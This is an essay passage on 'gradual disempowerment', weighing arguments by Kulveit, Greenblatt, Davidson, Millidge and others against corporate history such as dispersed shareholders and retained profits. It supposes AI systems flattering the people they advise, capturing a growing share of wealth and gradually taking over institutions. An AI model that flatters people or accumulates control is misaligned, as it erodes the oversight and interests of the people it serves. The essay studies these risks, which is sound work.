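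A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to want them to be skilled and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work, including the policing, the same could happen to other governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and states in this direction, because those that insisted on close human supervision would fall behind.

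This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what a company or ministry asked and none sought power for itself. People also can't easily use one institution to repair another. If wages disappear and the state supports everyone by taxing AI companies, people have an income again, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but lose their influence, and a worst one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

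### Whether people with power will keep it

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that everyone could lose power in this way if each AI system reliably served the particular people it worked for. He argued that shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their power, so before changing how an organisation is run, they can ask an AI adviser what will happen, and they will do something else if they would lose control. He pointed out that companies exist to benefit their shareholders, who do not benefit from ending up dead or powerless. He thought each person's self-interest would be enough to prevent this, without a broad agreement among them. He worried more that a few people would use AI to take power from everybody else.

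Tom Davidson reached a similar view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that if AI systems did all the work but earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that governments could tax any wages AI systems did earn. He found it hard to see how a president or the head of an AI company with honest advisers could lose power without noticing. He guessed that if AI systems did what people wanted, the loss of power by everyone was about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. He also thought a gradual problem would leave time to respond.

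Davidson then tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. People might prefer AI systems that flattered them to ones that warned them, and companies would sell what people preferred. Truthful advice would still exist, but only a minority would take it, and everyone else would ignore that minority.

Jan Kulveit replied that people who hold formal power can lose real power. British officials collect customs duties in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how they collect or spend the money. Kulveit also thinks that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. A ministry's AI system would probably be loyal to the ministry, and the minister might end up approving whatever it proposed.

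Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those two. If AI systems followed this pattern, they would have to overthrow a few governments before the rest gave up power.

The public company supports Kulveit's argument better than the monarchy does, although he does not use it here. Nobody overthrew the shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad, who kept votes they could not use. But most of them had never controlled the railroad, which limits the comparison.

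The larger owners who gave up control mostly sold it. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects powerful people to make such deals with AI, accepting a hundred years of wealth and influence in return for letting their AI systems take over afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. The families who sold their shares piecemeal in the 1940s made a milder bargain, in which each sale was sensible and the buyers could not reassemble the control the families had held. These families apparently valued other things more than power, which counts against the assumption that people will hold on to power because they value it. The founders of SpaceX and Anthropic show that owners who care enough about control can keep it.

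Small shareholders are also a problem for Greenblatt's claim that self-interest is enough. They looked after their own interests, yet together they controlled nothing. Better advice would not have changed this, because an honest adviser would have told a holder of a hundred shares not to pay for a proxy fight. Rockefeller had a large enough stake to act. None of the participants in the dispute draws the comparison, but if it holds, a president or the head of an AI company is in Rockefeller's position and an ordinary citizen is in the small shareholder's. That fits Davidson's prediction that power would become concentrated among a few people.

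One exchange about the paper concerned ordinary shareholders. A co-author admitted having very little idea what the companies in their own portfolio were doing, and suspected that many chief executives did not understand most of what went on in theirs. A critic answered that companies nevertheless mostly act in their shareholders' interests, which is why people are happy to buy shares. Both remarks are true of a disempowered principal who is getting good results. The two people disagree about the future because the critic expects the good results to continue without the principal's control.

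### Does competition punish those who stay in charge?

A defender of the paper proposed a simple model of the competition, with two teams each made up of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible within a week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must remain in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender predicted that Team A would win and that its people would no longer be in power.

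Greenblatt answered that B's AI could seek power just as hard as A's and leave its people to decide only how that power is eventually used, which would put B at very little disadvantage. The disadvantage is larger if B cannot yet trust its AI, but he thought B might have to accept it only once. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and stops for a month to make its AI safe. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, a chance of one in three. If the month's work succeeds half the time, B wins and stays in control in one case out of six, compared with one in two if it had not needed to stop. Greenblatt accepted that this was a large loss, but he attributed it to untrustworthy AI rather than to gradual disempowerment.

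Companies have been in a slower version of this competition for a century. Family firms, companies run by salaried managers and companies whose founders hold ten votes a share have all survived for decades, often in the same markets. This gives Greenblatt some support, because it suggests that a company can survive with an owner in charge. It is also a reason to doubt that competition reliably removes organisations that ignore their owners. But owners of large companies seldom approve decisions one at a time. If people insisted on reviewing each decision for a day while a rival's AI system decided in seconds, the disadvantage could be far greater than any that shareholders have imposed. That leaves the question of how much people can delegate to the system and still be able to overrule it later.

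### Shareholders whom companies no longer needed

The distinction between steering an institution and being needed by it applies to companies too, though Kulveit and colleagues do not use it that way. Shareholders could steer a company by voting and suing. Managers also needed them whenever the company had to sell new shares, and managers with a bad reputation would get a poor price. This need gave shareholders less influence as companies began to pay for their own growth.

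Berle took up this point in *The 20th Century Capitalist Revolution* (1954). Two decades earlier, he and Means had described boards that chose their own successors, which Dissent's *A. A. Berle and the Corporate Soul* calls "self-perpetuating oligarchies". Berle now argued that large companies raised most of their capital from their own profits and no longer had to submit their plans to the judgement of investors. For example, a company that earns $100 million a year and wants to invest $60 million can keep that amount, pay the other $40 million in dividends and never sell another share. Its managers don't need new money from shareholders to make the investment, whether or not shareholders approve of it.

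Berle was as interested in power here as in money. Lipartito and Morii, in *Rethinking the Separation*, warn against reading the modern concern with principal-agent conflicts back into his work with Means. In this respect Berle's question was closer to Kulveit's than to Hanson's, since a company might use retained profits very efficiently and still have escaped its owners' control.

Shareholders eventually received more money after this, which counts against the view that principals are protected mainly by being needed. The view does fit the earlier evidence, since the oil companies that Jensen criticised wasted much of their spare cash. But *Disgorge the Cash* (Mason, 2016) reports that payouts to shareholders had nearly doubled since the 1980s, and that in the second half of 2007 companies paid out more than they invested. In the 1960s and 1970s, an extra dollar of earnings or borrowing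 went with about 40 cents of extra investment. Since the 1980s, companies have invested less than 10 cents of each dollar they borrow, and their borrowing has become closely linked to payouts.

American companies were thus borrowing to pay people whose money they did not need. This is the best evidence in the corporate record for Greenblatt and Davidson, because it suggests that formal rights can keep working after the holder has stopped being useful. A share remains valid whether or not the company wants new capital, and a raider could still buy enough shares to replace the board. The payouts are evidence that shareholders did better, but not necessarily that they regained power. Managers probably made some of the payouts partly out of self-interest, since boards had by then given them shares and options, and an AI system with no use for money would not have that motive.

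The companies also operated in a society that still needed people. Judges enforced shareholders' rights, and the governments that paid those judges relied on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Shareholders lost their usefulness to companies, while other institutions stayed much as they were. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose their usefulness everywhere at roughly the same time, including to the state that enforces their rights. A company that funds itself from retained profits is a bit like a rentier state, since neither needs money from the people it is supposed to serve. But the citizens of a rentier state have no shares to sell to a raider, and they cannot appeal to a higher government that depends on them more.

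### Who owns the machines

If people's labour loses its value, they might still live well from what they own. Beren Millidge, whose argument Kulveit and colleagues cite, thinks ownership would not keep them in power for long. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics, so they were well placed to profit from factories and railways. But within a century or two they were minor figures. Most of the growth came from new kinds of business, and the landowners did not understand these well enough to buy into them early or to charge them enough for land.

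Millidge also makes the argument with arithmetic. Suppose people own everything at first, but AI systems capture 1% of people's remaining share in each round of growth. After n rounds people have 0.99ⁿ of the total, which falls below half after 69 rounds. If AI systems capture 10% each time, it falls below half after seven. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. People could still become far richer, since a small share of an enormous economy may be worth more than the whole of today's. The argument depends on AI systems keeping what they capture, and Davidson doubts that they would. If they compete with one another until their earnings only just cover the cost of running them, they will have nothing left to save.

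The two sides also disagreed about whether people could invest in the right things. Davidson expects AI systems to invest for them. One of Kulveit's allies replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which removes part of that obstacle. But its new shareholders can expect a share of the profits and no effective say in the company, so the sale supports Davidson's claim about income more than it supports any claim that investing gives people control.

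Millidge's last reason is the separation of ownership and control. He thinks investors already have little power over managers beyond preventing the worst abuses, and would have less over AI systems that were faster, better informed and working in industries nobody understood. The corporate record supports him on the weakness of scattered owners, but it does not show that weak owners necessarily receive a shrinking share of the returns. American shareholders gained income relative to workers after 1989, even though few of them had any control.

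In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider how governments might share out wealth if artificial general intelligence (AGI), including robots, made most labour unnecessary. They rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives individuals. The corporate comparisons below are not theirs.

| Proposal, from least control to most | What people get | Closest corporate counterpart |
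|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from whoever owns the machines | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from a state they can vote on | A company pensioner without shares |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital that the state owns and votes | A saver whose fund manager votes |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling | A small shareholder |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can redirect, stop or destroy | An owner who runs the business |

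Some people worry that a state might stop paying a basic income once citizens had nothing to offer in return. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, above all the elderly. But they understand why people might want a stronger guarantee. A kill switch would let owners turn off some machines in protest, much as workers now strike.

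The history of small shareholders is a warning about universal basic capital. If a government gave every adult a few voting shares in each AI company, it would recreate the dispersed ownership of the Pennsylvania Railroad, and nobody would have a large enough stake to justify the effort of voting. A sovereign wealth fund could vote the shares as a block, and Trammell and Ho agree that an assertive, democratically run fund might give citizens more control than shares of their own. But someone would then have to monitor the fund's managers too. Limits on selling shares would stop people from spending their capital and ending up poor, but they would also stop a bidder from buying enough votes to remove a bad board.

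Kill switches would let households shut down their machines in protest without winning a vote, but wouldn't solve the free-rider problem. Suppose a household's machines earn it $40,000 a year, and a month's shutdown by millions of households would force a company to change its policy. Each household that joins loses about $3,300, though its own machines make no difference to whether the protest succeeds. Unions have overcome the same problem with strike funds, solidarity and disapproval of people who keep working, so households might too, but they would need more than the switches.

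### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out how people fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's reading all of them make the problem worse. For example, losing jobs weakens people's political influence, which makes it easier to replace more of them. Jedlička thinks job losses could equally produce unions, protest parties and sabotage, any of which might slow or reverse the process.

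Jedlička recalls the Luddites, who destroyed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The direct effects of both were often short-lived. The people whom AI displaces may be better placed to organise, because many of them are skilled professionals, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on its use. Jedlička also expects opposition to such resistance, since people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies would have reason to defend them. Countries would probably diverge too, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could lead to very different results from the American approach. This makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

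Corporate history supports Jedlička's general point, although he does not discuss shareholders. Managers' drift from shareholders' interests provoked resistance, and managers then organised against that resistance. Anyone who had extended the trend of the 1950s would have predicted neither. But the takeover wave took thirty years to come. If AI systems replaced most workers within ten years, a response that slow would be too late to prevent it.

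Resistance also needs leverage. The Hollywood writers could bargain because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such leverage to disappear as AI systems take over the work. Shareholders relied on votes and legal claims that stayed valid when companies no longer needed their money. People who expect to lose their bargaining power as workers would therefore do well to obtain such rights while employers and governments still need their work. Trammell and Ho make a related point about timing, since they expect technology to widen the range of possible schemes but think politics may later narrow it.
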